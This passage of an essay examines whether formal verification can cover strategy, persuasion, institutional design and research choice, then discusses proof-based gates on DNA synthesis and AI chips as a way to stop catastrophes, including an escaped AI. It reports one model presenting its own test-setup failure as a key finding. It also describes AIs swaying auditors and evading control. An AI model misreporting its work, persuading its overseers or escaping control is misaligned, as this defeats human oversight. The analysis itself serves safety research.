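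Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer support that conclusion. The practical effect is less clear. Engineers check chip designs with programs that solve problems like 3-SAT, but a result about growth rates doesn't show how large a problem must be before the new algorithm is faster than those programs. It also remains unknown whether 3-SAT has a truly fast algorithm, which is the P versus NP question.

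These three results are a small sample, and a result can take decades to have effects outside mathematics. So far, though, the answer to Bob's question is the one he expected.

### Codes as a counterexample

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis differs from the other two results because it is an algorithm. A faster algorithm can have practical effects as soon as someone runs it, and in cryptography those effects could be large. A public key in RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, includes a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages or forge the signatures that the key protects. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, as it does for 91. An untrusted machine also can't do harm through its choice of correct answer, because N has only one pair of prime factors.

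From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. The record was then broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and ran it on idle machines, and neither record needed new mathematics.

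Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre fleets of GPUs. A rough calculation bears this out. The work needed by the best published method, the number field sieve, grows approximately as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, so a larger fleet or a longer run could handle it. A 2,048-bit number takes around a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. Public websites moved to 2,048 bits more than a decade ago, so the engineering of September 2026 threatens only old systems that nobody has updated. Only a better algorithm would threaten the rest.

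Such an algorithm may exist. On 2 December, US agencies announced that several AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption people use today (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not say which systems they meant. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the discoveries affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families that protect most internet traffic (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple were among the companies that backed the call (Chan 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity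 fears mount*).

If the discoveries are faster algorithms, they are the best counterexample the sceptics face. A short output that a program can check will have pushed governments and the largest technology companies to replace the encryption that protects much of the world's communications.

The safety of the replacement code, unlike an attack on it, has no certificate. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Parekh (2026), in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*, notes that even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish it. The new standards rest largely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which are also not proven to be hard. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that it said should "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Matishak and Martin report that the NSA left its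 lattice-based standards unchanged.

Organisations therefore have to switch from one unproven family of codes to another, and choose which systems to switch first. Anthropic had to decide whom to tell before publishing, and chose a group of outside cryptographers and the US government. A presidential order from June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the others. These are judgements about adversaries, budgets and risk, which no proof checker can verify.

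### Whether choosing the theorem is the real decision

A sceptic can reply to the cryptographic example that factoring matters because people in the 1970s chose to build secure communication on it. Before that, a fast factoring algorithm would have pleased number theorists but threatened nobody's security. On this account, the consequential decision was the choice of problem, which no program could have checked, and the theorem is important because of that choice. People also chose the problems behind the 2026 proofs. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and computer scientists posed the other two conjectures around 2000. Even the search for the Riemann proof had a human guide. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge steering it from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, with Claude making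 a crucial suggestion late on.

This answer would apply to every formal problem anyone has ever solved, since somebody chose each one. A sceptic who always credits the choice has therefore made the claim true by definition again. It is more useful to ask how much depends on choosing a problem well and how much on solving it. In codebreaking the choice is now easy, because every attacker knows that factoring is worth attacking, and success depends almost entirely on finding the algorithm. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of its own algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. 3-SAT had also been a famous target for years.

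Yudkowsky's field is in the opposite position. MIRI's researchers seldom knew which theorem they wanted, for reasons related to how researchers in general choose problems. When they did know, a prover would have saved them days. His argument is therefore strong evidence about whether proof alone can prevent an AI catastrophe, but weak evidence about consequential decisions as a whole, because some of those do depend on solving a known problem.

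As proofs become easier to produce, more fields will move towards MIRI's position. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. When a machine can settle most of the well-known questions in a field, its usefulness depends increasingly on someone thinking of the next question. People could ask the machine for the next question too, but they would then be acting on a suggestion that no verifier can score as a 1 or a 0.

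## Why strategy, persuasion, institutional design and research choice resist specification

Sceptics cite four kinds of consequential decision that they say no verifier can score: planning against an opponent, changing people's minds, designing institutions and choosing the next question to study. Each presents different obstacles to anyone writing a specification, though sceptics tend to treat the four as a single case. A surprising amount of institutional design can be specified.

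### Strategy

A strategy has leverage because it commits people and money in advance and determines which smaller decisions will come up. A planner might specify that a strategy must succeed whatever the opponent does, and computer scientists have fully met this specification for some games. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that a player of draughts (checkers) who makes no mistakes cannot lose. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the program doesn't have to predict its opponent, because the proof covers every legal reply. The rules of draughts provide a sound over-approximation of the opponent's behaviour, and they limit that behaviour enough to make the guarantee useful.

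No rules determine how the other side in a negotiation will respond. Economists have studied a very simple negotiation in laboratories since 1982. One person proposes how to split £10, and the other accepts or refuses. If they refuse, both get nothing. A model that allows for every possible response is sound but useless for choosing between a generous offer and an insulting one, because every proposal guarantees £0. A model that assumes people prefer any money to none implies that the best proposal is to keep £9.99, and the proof is valid. But that answer is often wrong, because real people often refuse offers of less than about a fifth of the money. A useful model would have to describe how the particular person on the other side will respond, and that person may respond differently on learning what the model predicts, just as anyone who discovers that the other side's software gives way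 after a third refusal will refuse three times.

The planner also has to know what the options are. When Egypt and Israel met at Camp David in 1978, Israel had occupied the Sinai peninsula for eleven years. Egypt wanted all of it back and Israel wanted to keep some. According to the negotiation scholars Roger Fisher and William Ury, people drew map after map that divided the land, and neither side would accept any of them. The eventual deal returned the whole of the Sinai to Egypt and kept Egyptian tanks out of large parts of it, which met Israel's concern about security. A program searching for the best border could have proved that no line was acceptable to both sides, but it would have missed this agreement because its options didn't include restrictions on tanks.

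In strategy, the world model is the first condition to fail. Even when the goal is clear, such as a treaty that both governments sign and keep, nobody can list what the other side might do or what the two might invent together.

The best evidence against the sceptic comes from games with hidden information and talking players. In 2015 Michael Bowling's group, also at Alberta, computed a strategy for a two-player form of poker that was so close to unbeatable that an opponent could not reliably expose its weakness in a lifetime of play. A strategy can therefore have a guarantee even when some cards are hidden. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players make and break alliances by private message. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than once. General-purpose models are improving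 at strategy too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

These results show that machines can do strategy, but they don't supply the missing guarantee. In a game with three or more players, two can gang up on a third, so even a flawless player may lose. Cicero's designers knew it was good only from how often it had won. That evidence requires an agreed way of scoring and many repetitions, and Egypt and Israel could not hold the Camp David talks 40 times to see which approach worked best.

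### Persuasion

Elections, laws, investments and charitable donations often depend on which side persuades more people. Persuasion also matters for AI safety, because an AI that can win over its auditors weakens every other safeguard that relies on their judgement.

Requiring every factual claim an AI system makes to be true, which software can check up to a point, wouldn't stop the system from misleading people. Suppose 95 percent of a town of a million people have had a vaccine that cuts the risk of hospital treatment by 90 percent. If 100 in every 100,000 unvaccinated people go to hospital, the patients will include 50 unvaccinated people and 95 vaccinated people. A chatbot could then truthfully tell a nervous parent that about two thirds of the patients had been vaccinated. Any fact-checker should pass that statement, but the parent may well conclude from it that the vaccine doesn't work.

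The specification fails because it doesn't capture what people want, which is for listeners to end up with better beliefs and not be harmed by acting on them. Specifying this would require a model of the listener. Cautiously assuming that a listener might do anything after hearing any statement doesn't help, because then only silence is provably safe.

A defender can reply that psychology no longer relies on guesswork, and two large sets of experiments support this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for an assigned position, and the researchers compared the change with a control group's.

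The models shifted people's opinions by roughly 9 points in a typical condition. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and more than a third of its effect remained a month later. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

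The second set compared AI with people who persuade professionally or in competition. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered bonuses for success. After the AI had beaten them, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Each shift in the table is relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

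| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to a human's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much listeners changed their views. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to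 how much of what they were told was false.

In the last experiment, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Persuasion can therefore be measured, both in changed attitudes and in money. Whether measuring it is enough to specify it depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign wants higher ratings on average, so a measurement of ratings is close to what it needs. The 2025 team trained a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, on 56,283 conversations. They then had a language model draft at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points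 to 9, which matched the effect of a far larger commercial model. The prediction could be wrong about any given listener, but a campaign that talks to a million voters can accept such errors.

These numbers are much less useful to someone who wants to protect the listener, because a 10-point rise in a rating looks the same whether the listener learned something or was misled. Optimising for that rise with a reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about two points in the open models where it worked best. Asking for facts had a larger effect. In one version of GPT-4o, 78 percent of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 percent were when it was told to concentrate on information. These results illustrate Goodhart's law in a sample of tens of thousands. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did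 not make it more persuasive. A rule against falsehoods might therefore make an honest persuader only slightly less persuasive, but the parent in the town with the vaccine would still be misled.

Treating the rating as the specification is also a problem because persuasive effects can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A measurement taken straight after the conversation therefore overstates the lasting change. It can also miss a lasting change in a few people, because an average doesn't show who changed their minds or what they did as a result.

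In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper that fits this pattern, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that automation now divides work by whether it can be measured, not by whether it is routine, and that AI keeps enlarging the measurable part. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Persuasion is work of this kind. Better measurement has so far helped the persuader more than the listener, because it is easy to measure whether persuaders get what they want but hard to measure whether listeners get what they need.

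### Institutional design

An institution's rules go on shaping decisions long after the people who wrote them have left. Economists have proved many theorems about how to design such rules, and governments use them, which counts against the sceptics' claim that this work can't be formalized. For example, the US communications regulator has raised more than $200 billion since 1994 by selling radio spectrum in auctions that economists helped to design.

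The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, shows how exact the theory can be. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth v to a bidder, and the highest bid from anyone else is p. A bidder who bids v wins and gains v − p if p is below v, and gains nothing otherwise. No other bid can do better, whatever p turns out to be.

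- A bid above v changes the result only if p lies between v and the bid. With v = £100, a bid of £120 and p = £110, the bidder wins and pays £110 for something worth £100.
- A bid below v changes the result only if p lies between the bid and v. With a bid of £80 and p = £90, the bidder loses an item that would have brought a gain of £10.

No bid does better than a truthful one, whatever the rivals do. If everyone therefore bids truthfully, the item goes to the person who values it most. The seller doesn't need to know what anyone wants or predict how anyone will behave, the two things that made negotiation so hard to specify. A negotiator has to face whatever moves the other side thinks of, whereas the designer of an auction decides which moves are allowed.

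The theorem holds only while people follow the listed rules. A dishonest seller who opens the envelopes early can add a fake bid of £99 and collect £99 from the bidder who wrote down £100. Two bidders can agree beforehand that one of them will bid low. The proof assumes that someone prevents such cheating.

It also takes the set of bidders as given. New Zealand sold radio spectrum by second-price auction in 1990. One winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The mathematics was sound, but too few serious bidders had turned up and the government had set no minimum price. The public could see how much more the winners would have been willing to pay. The auction was designed to give each licence to whoever valued it most, but voters also cared about revenue.

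Matching theory has dealt with harder goals than revenue. Many cities now assign pupils to schools by a procedure called *deferred acceptance*. Each pupil applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone with lower priority, and the process repeats until no rejected pupil has a school left to try. No pupil can gain by lying about their preferences. The result is also *stable*, meaning that no pupil is denied a school they prefer while it has a free place or admits someone with lower priority. A short program can check stability by going through every pupil and school.

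After New York adopted a version of the procedure in 2003, the number of pupils sent to a school they had not listed fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000. Pupils could also list twelve schools instead of five, so the procedure doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, a formal specification helped thousands of families a year, which is the best single piece of evidence against the sceptic in any of the four areas.

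Choosing the specification was a separate decision. Economists have proved that no procedure can always be stable and also rule out swaps that would leave some pupils better off and none worse off. When Boston replaced its system in 2005, officials had to choose between a procedure that was always stable and one that ruled out such swaps. They chose the stable one, partly because the other in effect let pupils trade their priorities. The officials thought this was the wrong way to treat a priority given for living nearby or having a sibling at the school, a judgment that no theorem could confirm or refute.

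Kidney exchange runs into all of these limits. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such pair, and software can find a set of swaps that provably allows the most transplants. But someone must first decide whether a child should count for more than an adult, or a hard-to-match patient for more than an easy-to-match one. Hospitals also choose which pairs to submit, and some have held back those that are easy to match. No court will order a person to give up a kidney, so surgeons often perform all the operations in a swap at the same time to prevent donors from backing out after their relatives have received one.

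With voting, the mathematics itself shows that somebody has to choose among goals. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A wins if the rule is to elect the candidate with the most first choices, of which A has 40. C wins if the last-placed candidate drops out and the other two go to a run-off, because B drops out and C beats A by 60 to 40. B wins if the winner must beat each rival one to one, because B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. A program can verify each count, so each candidate can prove a win under one of the three rules.

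No perfect voting rule exists either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of turning voters' rankings into a collective ranking can meet four modest-sounding conditions together, so anyone designing a constitution has to give up at least one. The method must accept any set of rankings, follow the voters when they are unanimous, rank two candidates only by how voters compare those two, and give no single voter the power to dictate the result.

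In institutional design, people can state requirements, model behaviour within the rules and run the checks. The first condition to fail is that the stated requirements should capture what people want, because people want different things, some of which are incompatible. Sceptics should concede more here than anywhere else. Choosing the goal is also not always the larger part of the problem. Most New York parents presumably agreed that a child should get a school on the family's list, but they had lacked a procedure that delivered it.

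### Research choice

There is a theorem even for decisions about what to research, which seem the furthest from having one. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to choose among projects when only the best result will be used, as when a company looks for a way to do a particular job. Suppose a safe project costs £2 million and is equally likely to be worth £8 million or £4 million. A long shot costs £1 million and has a 10 percent chance of being worth £30 million, but is otherwise worthless. Considered separately, the safe project has the higher expected profit, £4 million against £2 million.

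Weitzman's rule gives each project a score z, the value at which someone already holding a result worth z would be indifferent about running the project. It solves

cost = expected amount by which the result exceeds z.

For the long shot, 1 = 0.1 × (30 − z), so z is 20. For the safe project, z is 4. The company should run projects in descending order of z and stop once it has a result better than every remaining z. So it should try the long shot first, because success would save it the cost of the safe project. The expected profit is £5.6 million in this order and £5.4 million if the safe project goes first.

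This is an exact specification for a choice of research, and a program can check that a plan satisfies it. But the answer depends on the estimate that the long shot has a 10 percent chance of success. If the chance is below 1 in 26, or about 4 percent, the long shot's score drops below 4 and the company should not run it at all. A researcher who says 10 percent and a colleague who says 3 percent are both making reasonable guesses about something nobody has tried, and one result won't show which of them was right. With the theorem, the difficulty lies in the world model, which is the first condition to fail for a company comparing two methods for one job. A laboratory comparing a project in biology with one in AI safety can't even state the requirement, because its experts don't agree on the units for the value of a result.

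One way round this is to fix the measure of success and let AI systems search for ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Success was measured numerically, and the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15 percent of the published method's gains. This result gives little support to the approach, because good ideas can be hard to find even when they are easy to recognise.

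Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks where the hard part is recognising good work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks like those its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the output by the criteria it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those criteria. They point out that a task with a 65 percent score is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the rest.

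The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do. A checker that recomputed the 22 percent from the data would have approved it, because the number was accurate and only Astra's interpretation of it was wrong.

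Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, although they included the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two of the Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using models as graders.

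The 17-point gap is the most interesting of these results because the two models score about the same on the benchmark index. Benchmarks are mostly made of questions that a program can mark. If two models tie on those but differ this much when judged by people who know the job, the programs do not measure something that matters to an employer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has a similar impression of Astra. He finds it able to solve extremely hard problems and good at pleasing AI graders, but poor at working out what the user wanted. He is only one commentator, however, and the size of the gap might well change with another employer, since Epoch is a small organisation with a handful of tasks.

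Picking out the key finding is a small version of choosing what to research. Which number in a table of results is important depends on what readers already believe, what they are about to decide, and which surprises are likely to be errors. Nothing in the table itself identifies that number. People at Epoch can judge this without being able to write down their method as a program, and they agree well enough to run an organisation that relies on these judgments.

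Models may still improve at it. If the two rounds are comparable, the leading Claude model's score rose from 65 to 82 percent in under a month, and Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. A system that has seen enough examples can learn a task that resists specification. But Epoch could hand over the charts because its staff can recognize an acceptable one, whereas nobody at a laboratory choosing between two untried lines of research knows what the right answer looks like.

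## The reply that catastrophes must pass through physical and digital chokepoints

Defenders of formal verification can accept that nobody knows how to specify a good strategy or a good line of research. They mainly want to prevent catastrophes, and a plan for a catastrophe harms nobody until someone carries it out, which usually takes equipment. A group that wants to start an epidemic with an artificial virus needs DNA. An AI system that has escaped its owners' control needs chips to run on. The defenders would put a *gate* at steps like these, a device that carries out a request only if a trusted checker confirms that it meets a precise rule.

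### Gates that require a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the most sweeping version of this argument. They imagine terrorists who use an advanced AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and release it over a city from drones. They argue that provable rules could stop this attack at every stage. The design software would output a molecule only with a proof that it was safe for people. Data-centre chips would run only AI programs with a safety certificate, and chip factories would sell only chips with this check built in. The DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof before they operated.

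Secure hardware in each device would hold the rule and the proof checker. Anyone who wanted the device to act, including an AI, would have to send it a proof that the action complied with the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker that takes 300 lines of Python and can check any proof in standard mathematics. If sensors detected an attempt to open the device, the hardware would erase its cryptographic keys. AI systems could write the software and the proofs, but not the checker.

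They prefer proof to testing because a computer has a finite number of states. Either a safety property holds in all of them, in which case a proof exists, or some sequence of steps violates it, and a capable enough attacker may find that sequence. This is a good reason not to rely on tests for a computer considered on its own, but it is less persuasive for a DNA synthesizer, whose products may be harmless even though nobody understands the biology well enough to prove it.

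Tegmark and Omohundro also consider whether this is premature, since nobody can formally specify "don't harm humans". They reply that rules which are easy to specify would already bring large gains. One such rule is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which can be written down without describing who might want to get in or why. But a rule that is easy to specify can still permit too much. They repeat a report that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros. A lock that opened only for that code would have satisfied the login rule.

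Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. A chip might, for example, need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so that whoever issues them could slow or stop an AI system. A machine can easily check whether a token is current, but people would still have to decide when to stop issuing them. They would even guard against mass persuasion by requiring proof that a human is behind each social media account. That requirement doesn't depend on a definition of a misleading argument, but a person could still post one that an AI had written.

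Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalised the proposal in 2024 by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They point out that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system when they can't specify it for the parts. For example, nobody can define correct behaviour for the software that recognises objects in a self-driving car's camera images, but engineers can state formally that the car must not hit anything.

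They also require safety specifications that can be fully satisfied. An AI told to maximise a safety score can always gain by exploiting flaws in the score, whereas one told to keep a temperature below a limit gains nothing more once the temperature is below it. This makes Goodhart's law less of a problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an AI whose other goals require exceeding the limit still has a reason to look for a flaw in the specification.

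Both proposals specify which acts a gate may allow and leave the strategy behind those acts unspecified.

### Guarantees without predictions

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) uses temperature to illustrate how a gate can rely on a sound over-approximation instead of an exact prediction. A model can predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. A safety guarantee requires only that this bound be correct.

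Suppose an AI controls the heater in a tank of liquid that is at 20 degrees and must stay below 50. The engineers don't know exactly how fast the liquid will warm, but they know the heater can't raise it by more than 2 degrees a minute. If the AI asks to run the heater for 14 minutes, the gate allows it, because the liquid can reach 48 degrees at most. The gate refuses a request for 15 minutes, because the liquid might reach 50. Neither decision depends on why the AI wants the heat.

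This caution can make the gate refuse safe requests. If the liquid actually warms by 1.3 degrees a minute, a refused 20-minute run would have taken it only to 46 degrees. Allowing an unsafe request is worse. If someone has fitted a heater that can add 3 degrees a minute, the 14-minute run could take the liquid to 62 degrees even though the proof is still valid, because the model it relies on is no longer sound.

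Engineers can let the heater run longer by checking more often. The gate could approve one minute at a time, reading the thermometer before each, and switch the heater off as soon as another minute might reach 50 degrees. At 1.3 degrees a minute, the heater would then run for 22 minutes instead of 14. Ammann describes a general version in which an untrusted advanced controller runs the system for as long as a simpler backup could still bring it back to safety. The verifier needs to check only the next step or two, however long and obscure the AI's plan may be.

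The arrangement works only if the system has a safe state to return to. Switching off the heater stops the liquid from warming, but nobody can recall a virus after its release, so a gate on DNA synthesis has to be right the first time.

The defenders disagree about what rule that gate should enforce. Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens as one of the tasks that need no complex specification. Such a machine could work from a list of forbidden sequences, but it would then allow any dangerous sequence missing from the list. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's essay, prefers to allow only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. This rule blocks unknown viruses, but also new medicines until the board approves them. It is easy to check because the board has already made the difficult judgement about which sequences are safe.

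Ammann would base the rule on whether a virus can enter human cells. A critic had argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body, but Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less. The verifier would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The rule is deliberately too strict, and she accepts that it would forbid some helpful gene therapies. She would therefore permit many of the suspicious sequences once scientists had antibodies that neutralise them. She describes this plan as too hard for current capabilities.

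### Cutting every route

The chokepoint argument is easiest to state using a graph, with a point for each stage of an attack and an arrow for each way of getting from one stage to the next. A *cut* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the start to the catastrophe. If a working gate guards every arrow in a cut, the catastrophe can't happen, no matter who wants it or how cleverly they plan, so nothing upstream of the gates needs a specification.

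In a simplified version of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, attackers can get a virus design from an AI or a human expert, get the DNA from a commercial laboratory or their own synthesizer, and release the virus by drone or by hand. These choices make eight routes. Guarding the AI closes four of them, and guarding the drones as well closes two more. Guarding the laboratories and the private synthesizers instead closes all eight, because every route needs DNA from one or the other, even though the AI and the drones remain unguarded.

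The argument is fragile because it holds only if the gates block every route. If attackers can steal an existing virus, they have a ninth route that avoids DNA synthesis, and the same two gates are no longer enough. In a call for projects, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds work on verified systems, describes a similar asymmetry in computer security, where defenders have to secure every entry point but an attacker needs only one sufficient chain of weaknesses. Chokepoints reduce the number of places defenders have to secure, but defenders still have to find them all.

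### How much risk the gates leave

Real gates are likely to be incomplete and imperfect, so the more useful question is how much risk they leave. Let the coverage c be the share of total catastrophic risk that passes through a guarded chokepoint, s the chance that the specification permits the harmful act, and h the chance that the gate fails or someone evades it.

The share 1 − c never meets a gate, so it remains in full. On a guarded route, a gate stops the harm only if the rule forbids the act and the device enforces the rule. If these are independent, both happen with probability (1 − s)(1 − h), so the harm gets through with probability 1 − (1 − s)(1 − h). The share of the original risk that remains is therefore

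(1 − c) + c[1 − (1 − s)(1 − h)],

which simplifies to 1 − c(1 − s)(1 − h). The values below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Case | c | s | h | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 35% |
| Perfect specification | 0.7 | 0 | 0.02 | 31% |
| Wider coverage | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 16% |

Perfecting the specification cuts the risk by less than 4 percentage points, whereas raising coverage to 0.9 cuts it by almost 19. Adding a second gate to every guarded route helps only slightly more than a perfect specification. Even if the two gates fail independently, about 30 percent of the risk remains, because that share takes routes that have no gate. If both gates rely on the same faulty list or chip, the second may add nothing.

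These results depend on starting with good gates. If the specification permitted half of all harmful acts, 66 percent of the risk would remain. Fixing the specification would cut that to 31 percent, while raising coverage to 0.9 would cut it only to 56 percent. Which improvement matters more therefore depends on how well real gates work and how many catastrophes avoid them, and both are empirical questions.

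The formula also treats c as fixed, but adversaries change routes. Suppose 30 percent of those who would have used a guarded route switch to an unguarded one and succeed as often as they would have without any gates. Coverage then falls from 0.7 to 0.49, and 54 percent of the risk remains instead of 35. Adversaries can also raise s and h by searching for a harmful act that the rule permits or a flaw in the device. The formula is a better guide to accidents than to attacks, because the causes of an accident, such as a failing pump, don't adapt to the safeguards.

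### The scope the defenders concede

Ammann, who was then a technical specialist on ARIA's programme, thinks the approach works best in domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't present it as a remedy for every risk from AI, and considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are enough people for their behaviour to average out. A grid operator can predict the range of a city's electricity demand on a cold evening without knowing when any one household will boil a kettle, but a negotiator can't average out the behaviour of a single head of government.

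She doesn't think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe either, because conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice the AI believes is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

Ammann also assumes a limit on the AI's capabilities. It might manipulate anyone who talks to it or copy itself onto other computers, but it can't discover new physical principles just by thinking. An AI that found an effect missing from the world model could cause harm without breaking any rule the gate enforces.

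These concessions put much of strategy and persuasion outside the method. Ammann replies that many narrow applications can add up to broad protection. Verified chips and software, together with secure power and water systems, would limit the damage anyone could do, including someone persuaded to help an AI.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper but did not sign it, objected in the comments on her essay that advocates describe the method as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for near-future AI in general when discussing its importance. In the formula, that would mean taking low values of s and h from electricity grids and a high value of c from catastrophes of every kind. The warning is fair, because an estimate of the remaining risk is meaningful only if all three numbers describe the same gates.

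His other complaint, that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its guarantee were real, is weaker. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If a thermometer shows the tank warming by 3 degrees a minute, the operators can see that the model is wrong while there is still time to switch the heater off.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious answer to people who doubt that good world models are possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they reason that a world predictable enough for such plans must be predictable enough to model. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow that people will have the model in time, or in a form they can audit, because a dangerous AI could have an accurate model that nobody else can read.

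### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA has backed the idea with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. At the programme's launch, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director and a lead author of the 2024 paper, wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow but valuable domain. Candidates included balancing an electricity grid and planning clinical trials.

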